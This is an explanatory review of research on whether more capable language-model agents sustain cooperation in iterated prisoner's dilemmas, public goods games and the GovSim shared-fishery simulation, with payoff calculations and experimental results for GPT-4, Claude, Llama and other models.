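# Model capability and sustained cooperation among language-model agents in repeated dilemmas and shared resources

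## Repeated dilemmas, shared resources and what is measured

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains, at least in the short run, by taking more or giving less, but all are worse off if everyone does so. Overfishing is the standard example. Economists and biologists have long studied such situations through simple games for points or money. Since 2023, researchers have also run these games with large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the players. A prompt describes the rules and the play so far, the model replies with a move, a program works out the payoffs, and the next round begins. Much of this research is about whether more capable models, meaning models that do better on tasks with right answers, also keep cooperation going for longer. Some game theory is needed first, because cooperating in a repeated game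 can be shrewd or naive, depending on how long the game will last and on the partner.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave the game its name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. Both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, they earn the following (A's points come first):

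| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order create the same dilemma. Game theorists call them the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). For repeated play, they usually also require 2R to exceed T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every round.

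### What repetition changes

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember earlier rounds. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" make the same move whatever the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every later round.

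Whether self-interested players keep cooperating depends a good deal on what they know about when the game will end. If they know it lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to protect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection throughout. Yet people mostly cooperate in long games of fixed length until the last few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a weakness in the argument, which requires each player to keep expecting strictly rational play from a partner whose long run of cooperation has already contradicted that expectation. So a language model that cooperates in round four of ten may have missed the induction, or it may have predicted, sensibly enough, that its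 partner would not act on it.

Now remove the known last round. After every round the game continues with probability δ, and a player facing grim trigger compares two streams of points. Continued cooperation earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defection earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

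Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ, the chance of another round, must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8, whereas at δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3.

This calculation assumes that the partner plays grim trigger. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments with people, also gives a stricter test for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With the payoffs above, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Between those values, two players who trust each other can sustain cooperation, but a player who thinks the two strategies equally likely does better by defecting.

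Mutual grim trigger is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching strategy alone. Mutual always defect is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ, because cooperating with a partner who never cooperates only loses points. The folk theorem generalises this. Informally, if the future matters enough to the players, some equilibrium can produce almost any average payoff that the game allows and that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Here, that includes three points a round, one point a round and many averages in between.

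Repetition makes both the efficient and the inefficient outcome stable. An agent that calculates perfectly but expects its partner to defect will correctly choose to defect as well. Whether capable models reach the efficient outcome therefore depends on their expectations about their partners rather than on their skill at the game.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants, who played one repeated game after another. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the opening round where an equilibrium could sustain cooperation, compared with 14% where none could. The incentives clearly had an effect, but about half of the experienced players still opened with defection when cooperation could be sustained. Uncertainty about the partner may not fully explain this. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an economics experiment, paired people with a robot they knew would play grim trigger, so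 they only had to weigh the present gain from defecting against the future loss. Studies of language models often use scripted partners in the same way.

### Larger groups and shared stocks

With more than two players the same tension appears in the public goods game. Each of n players has an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by k and divides it equally among everyone, contributors or not. Player i earns

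π_i = e − c_i + (k/n)(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n).

Each unit contributed to the pot returns k/n to the contributor and k to the group as a whole. When k is between 1 and n, contributing therefore lowers the player's own payoff but raises the group's total. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-or-nothing version with e = 1 and k = 2. In a group of four, each player earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider, who takes the benefit without contributing, earns 2.5, and a lone contributor earns 0.5, so the payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. The study also tests groups of up to 256 with k still at 2, and at that size a contributor gets back less than a hundredth of what it contributed. Players in a group also can't retaliate against a free-rider alone unless the rules add a targeted penalty. They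 can only stop contributing, which hurts everybody.

In a donor game, one player gives up points and a single partner, rather than a shared pot, receives a multiple of them. The giver can profit only later, if others who know of the gift are generous to the giver in turn, so cooperation depends on reputation.

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock, and what remains regrows before the next round. Heavy use in one round leaves less for everyone in later rounds, and enough of it destroys the stock permanently.

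Cooperation fails in different ways in these games, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses them to distinguish direct defection, free-riding, failures of coordination and delayed collective harm. Delayed harm needs particular care with language models, because an agent can cause it through ignorance as well as greed, and its behaviour can look the same either way. An agent that overestimates how fast fish stocks recover, for example, will overfish even if it doesn't value its own catch over the group's.

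### Capability and disposition

There is a decent argument that more capable models should cooperate more. The benefits of restraint come later, and a weak model may fail to predict that this year's catch determines next year's stock, that defecting now loses points for many rounds, or that a partner with a record of generosity is worth keeping. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier work in which smaller models often exhausted a shared resource.

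There is an equally plausible argument for the opposite, because the case for defection also takes some reasoning. A capable player notices that defection dominates in a single round, that nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and that in a large group its own contribution hardly affects its own return. The experiments in *Corrupted by Reasoning* itself support this argument, since reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, cooperated less in a public goods game.

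Neither argument accounts for the agent's goals. Recognizing that defection earns 5 points instead of 3 leads an agent to defect only if it is trying to increase its own score. The literature therefore separates capability from disposition, which here means the way a model tends to choose when it understands the game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for proposals from a funder in this field, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) concludes that certifying agents for economic dealings based on capability benchmarks will miss whether those agents cooperate.

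The two are harder to tell apart in an experiment than to define. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to do so in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of one model each hold some of 100 pieces of information, and each needs four particular pieces to finish a task. Any agent can ask any other for a piece. Sending one carries no penalty, and the sender keeps it. All agents are prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 17% of the tasks that a perfect policy completes, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50%.

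To find out why, the researchers automated either the requests or the answers. When a program answered every request truthfully, o3 rose to 94.9%, so it evidently knew what to ask for and when to hand in a task. When the program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, the group reached 15.2%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the reverse pattern, with 25.6% when the answers were automated and 86.4% when the requests were. The overall score alone would have made both models look like poor cooperators, without showing this difference.

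The decomposition is less clear-cut than it looks, though. In ordinary play o3-mini answered 94.6% of the requests it received, yet its groups fell to 17.2% once requests were sent automatically. Plain unwillingness to share does not explain that drop, and the flood of automatic requests may itself have interfered. The task is also not a social dilemma, because agents give up nothing by helping. Yadav and colleagues report that capability does not predict performance (a correlation of 0.16 with scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models), but this result is based on eight models, too few to rule out a sizeable relation in either direction.

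Understanding a game includes both predicting an opponent's move and choosing a good response to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A person who learns that the opponent only ever plays rock will predict rock and play paper, but a language model may predict rock correctly and then play scissors. This error is not a preference for losing, and a test that asked only for the prediction would miss it.

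A similar worry applies to results that look good. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that cooperation in toy games may reflect strategic incompetence. If an agent is bad at pursuing goals, its cooperative moves don't reveal its intentions, and they may disappear as it improves. She adds that the classic games very probably occur in the training data, so a model may be reproducing a textbook discussion of the prisoner's dilemma. One remedy is to change the payoffs or the horizon and see whether play changes. Against grim trigger, an agent trying to maximize its own points should play differently at δ = 0.25 than at δ = 0.75, while an agent with a fixed habit of cooperating will play the same way at both.

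### Self-play, cross-play and fixed strategies

The most common number in this literature is the cooperation rate, the share of moves in which an agent cooperates. What it means depends on who holds the other seats. In self-play every seat goes to a copy of the same model; in cross-play different models meet; and a fixed strategy is a scripted opponent such as tit-for-tat or always defect. Over ten rounds, the four strategies defined above would produce these cooperation rates:

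| Strategy | Against its own copy | Against always defect | Against a partner that defects only in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Self-play cannot distinguish between the agents in the top three rows, although they would be very different to deploy. Over ten rounds against always defect, the unconditional cooperator scores 0 and its opponent scores 50, while tit-for-tat scores 9 and its opponent scores 14. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from altruism that others can exploit, because few people would deploy an exploitable agent.

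Two conditional rates are more informative than the overall one. Reciprocation is how often an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and forgiveness is how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocation rate of 100% and a forgiveness rate of 0%. Some forgiveness is useful when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each have even a small chance of a wrong move, one slip sets off a long chain of alternating retaliation, and over a long game their average score falls to 2.25 points a round, the same as for two players who choose at random. Generous tit-for-tat, a variant that forgives a quarter of defections with these payoffs, largely avoids this. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so they also slip. A poor result in self-play may therefore come from two retaliators that would each have done well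 with a more forgiving partner.

Cross-play results also depend on which opponents are included. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entries, but finished fourteenth of fifty against a different field in a close replication some 25 years later. No strategy does best against every set of opponents, and a cross-play ranking of language models likewise holds only for the models included.

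More cooperation is not always better, even when the opponents are fixed. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, a group escapes a disaster if enough members contribute. The total payoff peaks when exactly the required number do, and any further contributions are wasted. In their common-pool game, the group does best if everyone shows restraint until the final round and then takes as much as possible. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) adds that the wording of such games can make agents seem more cooperative than they are. A prompt that states both a group target and a fixed number of rounds practically suggests an equal split, and an agent that does the division and contributes its share every round will look cooperative whatever the incentives are.

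## GPT-4 and earlier models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers at Helmholtz Munich and the University of Tübingen were among the first to have language models play repeated games with each other. Their 2023 preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, covered OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 with two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All of these models now have newer successors.

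The prompt gave the payoffs in plain sentences, called the two options F and J, and listed the moves so far. The model answered with a single letter. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this. The researchers also tried six smaller open models, but more than 95% of the time these picked whichever option came first in the prompt, so their cooperation rates would have reflected only the order of the options.

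The five remaining models played 1,224 games from six families of two-player games. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest (0.854), followed by text-davinci-003 (0.839), Claude 2 (0.814), text-davinci-002 (0.730) and Llama 2 (0.697). GPT-4 also scored highest in the prisoner's dilemma family (0.871). Akata and colleagues conclude that larger models generally did better.

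But this score rewards exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers examined most closely, players get 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets none. A model would score 0.8 if both players cooperated in all ten rounds, but 1 if it always defected against a partner that always cooperated. GPT-4's lead is therefore not evidence that it sustained cooperation.

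### What one unforgiven defection costs

To test whether the models could rebuild trust, Akata and colleagues wrote a scripted partner that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round one, got nothing, and then defected in every remaining round. With the payoffs above, its possible replies to that first defection compare as follows over the ten rounds:

| Reply to the defection | GPT-4 | Partner | Total |
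|---|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate again (GPT-4's choice) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Cooperate straight away | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 gained 18 points by never forgiving, but its partner lost 72, so the pair lost 54. They lost points because mutual cooperation yields a combined 16 points per round, while any other pair of moves yields 10.

GPT-4 came out ahead only because the scripted partner never retaliates. If the partner defected in round one and then played tit-for-tat, it would cooperate in round two, but GPT-4 would defect, and the partner would then defect from round three on. Both players would finish with 50 points, 22 fewer than GPT-4 could have earned by continuing to cooperate.

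The researchers call GPT-4 "unforgiving", but its behaviour is mostly a failure to reciprocate cooperation. GPT-4 moves immediately after a defection by its partner only once, in round two. In rounds three to ten, it defects all eight times even though its partner cooperated in the previous round.

The result held under many changes to the prompt. The researchers reordered and renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, and ran longer games. Across the combinations of option names, order and units, the rate of mutual cooperation exceeded 10% only twice, both times with coins. They also told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the maximum possible against this partner. GPT-4 may have understood the script and tried to maximize its points,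 or it may defect whenever the prompt mentions a defection. This condition alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Games that need turn-taking

GPT-4 gains nothing from its rigidity in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Matching on GPT-4's preferred option gives it 10 points and its partner 7, matching on the other reverses those scores, and a mismatch gives both players nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that alternates. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time and matched its partner in only half the rounds. It scored 50 points and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 85.

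When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from round five, and from round three when it was only watching the game. But it didn't act on these predictions when choosing its own moves, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. When the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, GPT-4 began to alternate from round five. So GPT-4 had failed to alternate at least partly because it didn't use what it knew.

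The researchers then had 195 people play both games, each against either the ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicts the other player's move first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched more often and scored higher with the predicting version. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not differ detectably. Prediction helps most when the only obstacle is not knowing what the other player will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who correctly predicts cooperation still has a reason to defect, because defecting scores higher in that round.

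### Random partners and longer games

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found rather more cooperation from Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5. Their games lasted 100 rounds and used the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. They told the models the length of the game and the goal of getting as many points as possible in the long run. They ran each game 100 times against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability.

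Before relying on the models' moves, the researchers checked whether the models understood the prompt. They asked the models about payoffs, past moves and running totals, and accuracy was 80% to 100% on most questions. An earlier prompt didn't include running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and did it badly.

The amount of history in the prompt also affected cooperation. Against a partner that always defects, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within five to ten rounds. With the full history in its prompt, it then gradually resumed, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The return to cooperation would have scored as high forgiveness, but it probably came in part from the model's difficulty with long prompts. Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round window for the main experiment.

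The three models then responded very differently to the partner's rate of defection:

- Llama 2 hardly cooperated at all with partners that defected 60% of the time or more. Its cooperation rose most steeply when the partner's defection rate fell to between 40% and 30%.
- Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with any partner that ever defected, and almost always with one that never did.
- GPT-3.5 still cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with partners that defected more than half the time, but it didn't reach full cooperation even with a partner that never defected.

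Llama 3, the newer and more capable of the two Llama models, cooperated less. This comparison covers only two models from one developer, and the design makes it hard to say which played better. A random partner's moves don't depend on what the model does. If the partner cooperates with probability α, defecting earns an average of 1 + 4α points a round and cooperating earns 3α, so defecting always earns 1 + α more. Llama 2's greater tolerance therefore earned it fewer points. Even Llama 3 gave up about 2 points a round by cooperating with a partner that would never have punished it. It couldn't have known this without trying a defection, and its caution would have been sensible against most human partners.

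The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. The human results come from experiments in which people played other people, who could react to their moves, and usually did not know which round would be the last. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, matched their prompts to established human experiments and still found that open models generally cooperated more than people. The gap was widest when the partner changed every round, with people cooperating 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%. With a new partner each time, there is no relationship to protect, so a high rate could reflect kindness or a failure to take the changed situation into account.

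### Is it a flaw never to forgive?

In a game without mistakes, every defection is deliberate. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat does as well as never forgiving, because retaliation alone provides the protection. A permanent grudge does better against a partner that defects in every odd round and cooperates in every even one. With the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, it earns 70 points over ten rounds, while tit-for-tat earns 50. GPT-4's policy of never forgiving is therefore a reasonable defence against repeat offenders, but against a partner that has truly reformed it only exploits that partner's cooperation, at least until the partner stops cooperating.

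If each player makes the wrong move by accident 5% of the time, the chance that both get through nine rounds without an error is 0.95 to the power of 18, or about 40%. Two players who never forgive a defection would therefore lose their cooperation before the last round in about three games out of five, even if neither meant to defect.

How much benefit of the doubt a partner deserves can be worked out. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) considers a partner that is either cooperative or hostile and whose moves misfire with probability ε. An agent with prior confidence p per round in the partner's good intentions should put k defections in h rounds down to error when

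k < ½ [ h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) ].

At ε = 5%, a defection in the only round so far is excusable only if p is above 0.95. After one cooperative round, p above 0.71 is enough, and after nine cooperative rounds p need only exceed about 0.1. The scripted partner that GPT-4 met had exactly this record, a bad start and then nothing but cooperation. Hardening after round one was defensible in a noisy game, but staying hard until round ten was not. (The formula only concerns what the partner intends. An agent that cares only about its own points may still exploit a partner it believes to be kind.)

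GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. Akata and colleagues took this idea from experiments in which people forgave more after learning that other players sometimes err. The partner still followed its script and the game still had ten rounds, so cooperating again lowered GPT-4's own score and raised the joint total. GPT-4's continued defection was evidently not a fixed feature of the model, since one added piece of information about the partner could end it.

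A short game without mistakes favours a grudge, but the other evidence suggests that GPT-4 had not recognised this.

The researchers found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round. People, by contrast, often cooperate more when future rounds are likely. GPT-4 also opened by cooperating, which a player reasoning backwards from round ten would not do. Its refusal to cooperate again after a defection suited the ten-round game, but the game's length does not seem to have been the reason for it.

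Later tests found more conciliatory play. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and describes them as slow to defect first, quick to answer a defection, and generous. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) used a profit game with graded moves. The opponent turned aggressive in round six, and the agent retaliated. When the opponent made a large concession in round seven, the agent returned to its cooperative level in the same round. GPT-4's partner had offered only ordinary cooperation, without a comparable concession.

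### The strategies of five later models

A single game shows what a model did against one partner, and leaves open what it would have done against others. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked for the strategy directly. A rule that looks back only one round needs just five entries: what to do in the first round, and what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. The researchers put each of these situations to each model 50 times, with neutral option names and the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. The models cooperated this many times out of 50:

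| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only partner defected | Only model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's strategy is grim trigger, and Llama's is close to generous tit-for-tat. Claude's matches Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which the partner alone defected. Gemini's resembles win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored 3 or 5 and otherwise switches. GPT-5's is between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver.

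Under these rules, the models would play quite differently against the partner that defects once and then always cooperates. GPT-4o, like GPT-4, would never cooperate again, and Gemini almost never would. Claude would retaliate once and then cooperate. GPT-5 would return to cooperation after about two rounds on average, and Llama would often not retaliate at all.

When two copies of Claude play each other and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round while the first cooperates. This swaps their roles, so they keep taking turns exploiting each other until a second mistake breaks the cycle. Two copies of GPT-5 escape the cycle more easily, because the copy that has just exploited its partner defects again in 23 of 50 cases. That leads to mutual defection, after which both cooperate.

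Forgiver can also be exploited. In an endless game, a partner that always defects earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, for an average of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, while Claude averages half a point. If there is any chance of the game ending, the partner expects to earn more by defecting, because the 5 comes first. This is why Pal and colleagues class Claude's rule as an equilibrium in an infinite game but not in one that lasts 100 rounds on average. Claude's rule still won 12 of their 15 tournaments among the five inferred strategies. Those opponents nearly always cooperate until provoked, so few of them would have exploited it.

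This method is limited because a model asked only about the last round may act differently when given more history. Claude did so when the prompt described two rounds, defecting even after mutual cooperation in the last round if its partner had exploited it in the round before.

### Do the models respond to the length of the game?

Pal and colleagues next told the models how likely the game was to end after each round. Claude kept the same strategy throughout, and Llama played grim trigger at every value. GPT-4o varied only in how it reacted to mutual defection, with no clear direction. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the game got shorter (again out of 50):

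| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperates in the first round | GPT-5 cooperates after it alone defected | GPT-5 cooperates after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 43 | 50 |
| 10% | 45 | 42 | 49 |
| 20% | 30 | 39 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | 32 |

Llama always plays grim trigger, which remains an equilibrium at all four values because they stop exactly at its one-half threshold. Gemini and GPT-5 adjust their strategies in the expected direction, but those strategies are not equilibria at any of the values. A model can therefore pass the equilibrium test here without adjusting to the game's length. By contrast, according to Pal and colleagues, even a small stated chance of the game ending made GPT-4 defect in every round.

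Telling the models which round is last gives a clearer test. The models played each other and themselves, once after being told that the game would last at least ten rounds and once after being told that it would last exactly ten. In the first version, every model cooperated throughout. In the second, only GPT-5 defected, and only in round ten. The other four gave up 2 points they could have gained by defecting in that round without risking retaliation.

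GPT-5 did not extend this reasoning back to round nine, but it had no reason to against these partners. Defecting only in round ten earns 32 points against a partner that otherwise cooperates, while defecting in rounds nine and ten earns 30 if the partner retaliates. GPT-5 therefore played more capably and was no less cooperative until the final move.

Cooperation can be judged against backward induction only if the models know when the game ends. The second version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first, which had applied this standard to a 15-round game even though the prompt never stated the number of rounds.

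Some of the cooperation looks like habit. In one version of the game, Pal and colleagues set the payoffs so that mutual defection paid each player 10 points, the same as mutual cooperation, and a lone defector got 20. Cooperating had no advantage under these payoffs, yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with it all 50 times. Gemini did so 14 times and GPT-5 eight times.

A change of wording can easily break the habit. The standard prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from opening with cooperation almost every time to never doing so. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation, but Llama switched from its generous strategy to grim trigger. Fontana and colleagues had found grim trigger in Llama 3, using a prompt that also told the model to get as many points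 as possible. The apparent shift toward generosity from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the model.

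## The GovSim experiment with a shared fishery, pasture and river

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond directly to a partner's defection, and the prompt states the payoffs. People who share a resource have a harder task because they must also work out how much they can take without depleting it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this task using GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Most of the models destroyed the resource almost at once, and those that preserved it were among the most capable of the time. The researchers link the failures to weak reasoning about long-term consequences and about other agents. If they are right, cooperation over shared resources should improve as models become more capable.

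### Five fishermen and one lake

Each run has five agents, all copies of the same model, so this is self-play. In the fishery version they are fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and all five choose at the same moment.
2. A scripted mayor announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
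3. Each agent notes what it wants to remember, and these notes appear in its later prompts.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out the tons one by one at random until none are left. If all five agents ask for everything, each gets about 20 tons. A run lasts twelve months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons.

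The prompt gives the rules, including the doubling, and a worked example. Every ton earns a fisherman a thousand dollars, and his goal is to earn as much as he can over many months. The prompt contains no instruction to be cooperative or greedy. It also gives no end date, so the agents can't use backward induction from a known last month.

The pasture and river versions use the same arithmetic as the fishery but change the story. In the pasture, five shepherds decide how many flocks to bring to 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the river, five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water. Only the story changes, so if a model does well in one version and badly in another, the difference comes from the wording.

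### What restraint is worth

Suppose that each of the five fishermen takes 10 tons every month, and compare this with catches of 12:

| Month | Stock if each takes 10 | Group's catch | Stock if each takes 12 | Group's catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 to 12 | 100 | 50 a month | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **600** | | **160** |

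The fishermen can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but catching 12 tons each empties the lake in the third month, when they want 60 tons and find only 40. Taking the extra 2 tons each reduces the group's yearly catch by almost three quarters, although it looks harmless in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. With a stock of h and a total catch of X, next month's stock is 2(h − X), capped at 100. This is at least h whenever X is at most h/2. The threshold is therefore half the stock, or a tenth of the stock for each of the five agents.

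Fishing at the threshold only keeps the stock at its current level. If the lake has fallen to 80 tons, catches of 8 tons each keep it at 80. To refill it, the fishermen have to leave 50 tons in the water, which means taking 6 tons each for a month. They can then go back to 10 tons each.

The fishery is a social dilemma because one fisherman can gain by taking more fish even though the group loses. If the lake is full and one fisherman raises the total catch from 50 tons to 51, the next month begins with 98 tons. The group can then take only 48 tons if it wants to refill the lake, 2 tons fewer than before. If the five fishermen share that loss equally, each loses 0.4 tons, so the one who took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the group is one ton behind. Leaving that ton in the lake would have been like contributing to a five-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, in which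 each unit contributed also returns 0.4 to the contributor.

An agent can therefore gain by taking slightly too much, but it would lose by emptying the lake while the others hold back. If its four partners each take 10 tons, it could take the remaining 60 and end the game, but it would get 120 tons by taking 10 a month for the year. Even a selfish agent should therefore leave enough fish to continue if it is patient and trusts the others. If it expects the others to take everything this month, it has no reason to hold back, because there will be no fish left to protect. So restraint by everyone and overfishing by everyone can both sustain themselves, much like mutual grim trigger and mutual always defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

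### Which models kept the resource alive

The main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Survival time is the number of months it lasts, so a run that empties the lake immediately scores 1. Efficiency compares the group's total catch R with the 600 tons that it could take by fishing a full lake at the threshold all year:

U = 1 − max(0, 600 − R)/600.

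A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons and has an efficiency of 16.7%.

Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times with each model, which makes 15 runs per model. Their results tables cover 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and the Qwen series. Five of them ever got through a full year:

| Model | Fishery (of 5) | Pasture (of 5) | River (of 5) | Survival rate | Mean efficiency |
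|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% | 49% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 26% |

The other eleven models never did, and seven emptied the resource in the first month of all 15 runs. They include Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, so some large models failed too.

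Capability here means size, price tier or generation, and within some families survival rises with it. Among the three Claude 3 tiers, Haiku, the cheapest, lasted 1 month on average, Sonnet 1.3 and Opus 6.9. OpenAI's models went from 1.1 months for GPT-3.5 to 3.9 for GPT-4, 6.6 for GPT-4-turbo and 9.3 for GPT-4o. All three sizes of Llama 2 lasted exactly one month, so no trend can be seen among models too weak to begin succeeding. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, reproduced the claims about model scale. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) still builds on GovSim.

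The order among the leaders is much less certain. One run changes a model's survival rate by 6.7 points, and GPT-4o's eight successes in 15 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The runs may also not be independent. The researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so repeated runs of the same version had little room to differ. Cost probably limited the number of runs, since a full simulated year with GPT-4 cost about $30.

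The models' ranking also changes with the scenario. Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture but emptied the river in the first month of every run. GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in every run but always destroyed the pasture in the second month. Across all 16 models, the resource survived in 16 of 80 fishery runs, 5 of 80 pasture runs and 4 of 80 river runs. In the fishery the agents only have to count fish, whereas in the other versions they have to convert flocks into hectares or pallets into clean water. That extra step may have made the limit harder to notice. GPT-4o's first place also did not carry over to a donor game played over several generations of agents, where it cooperated very little.

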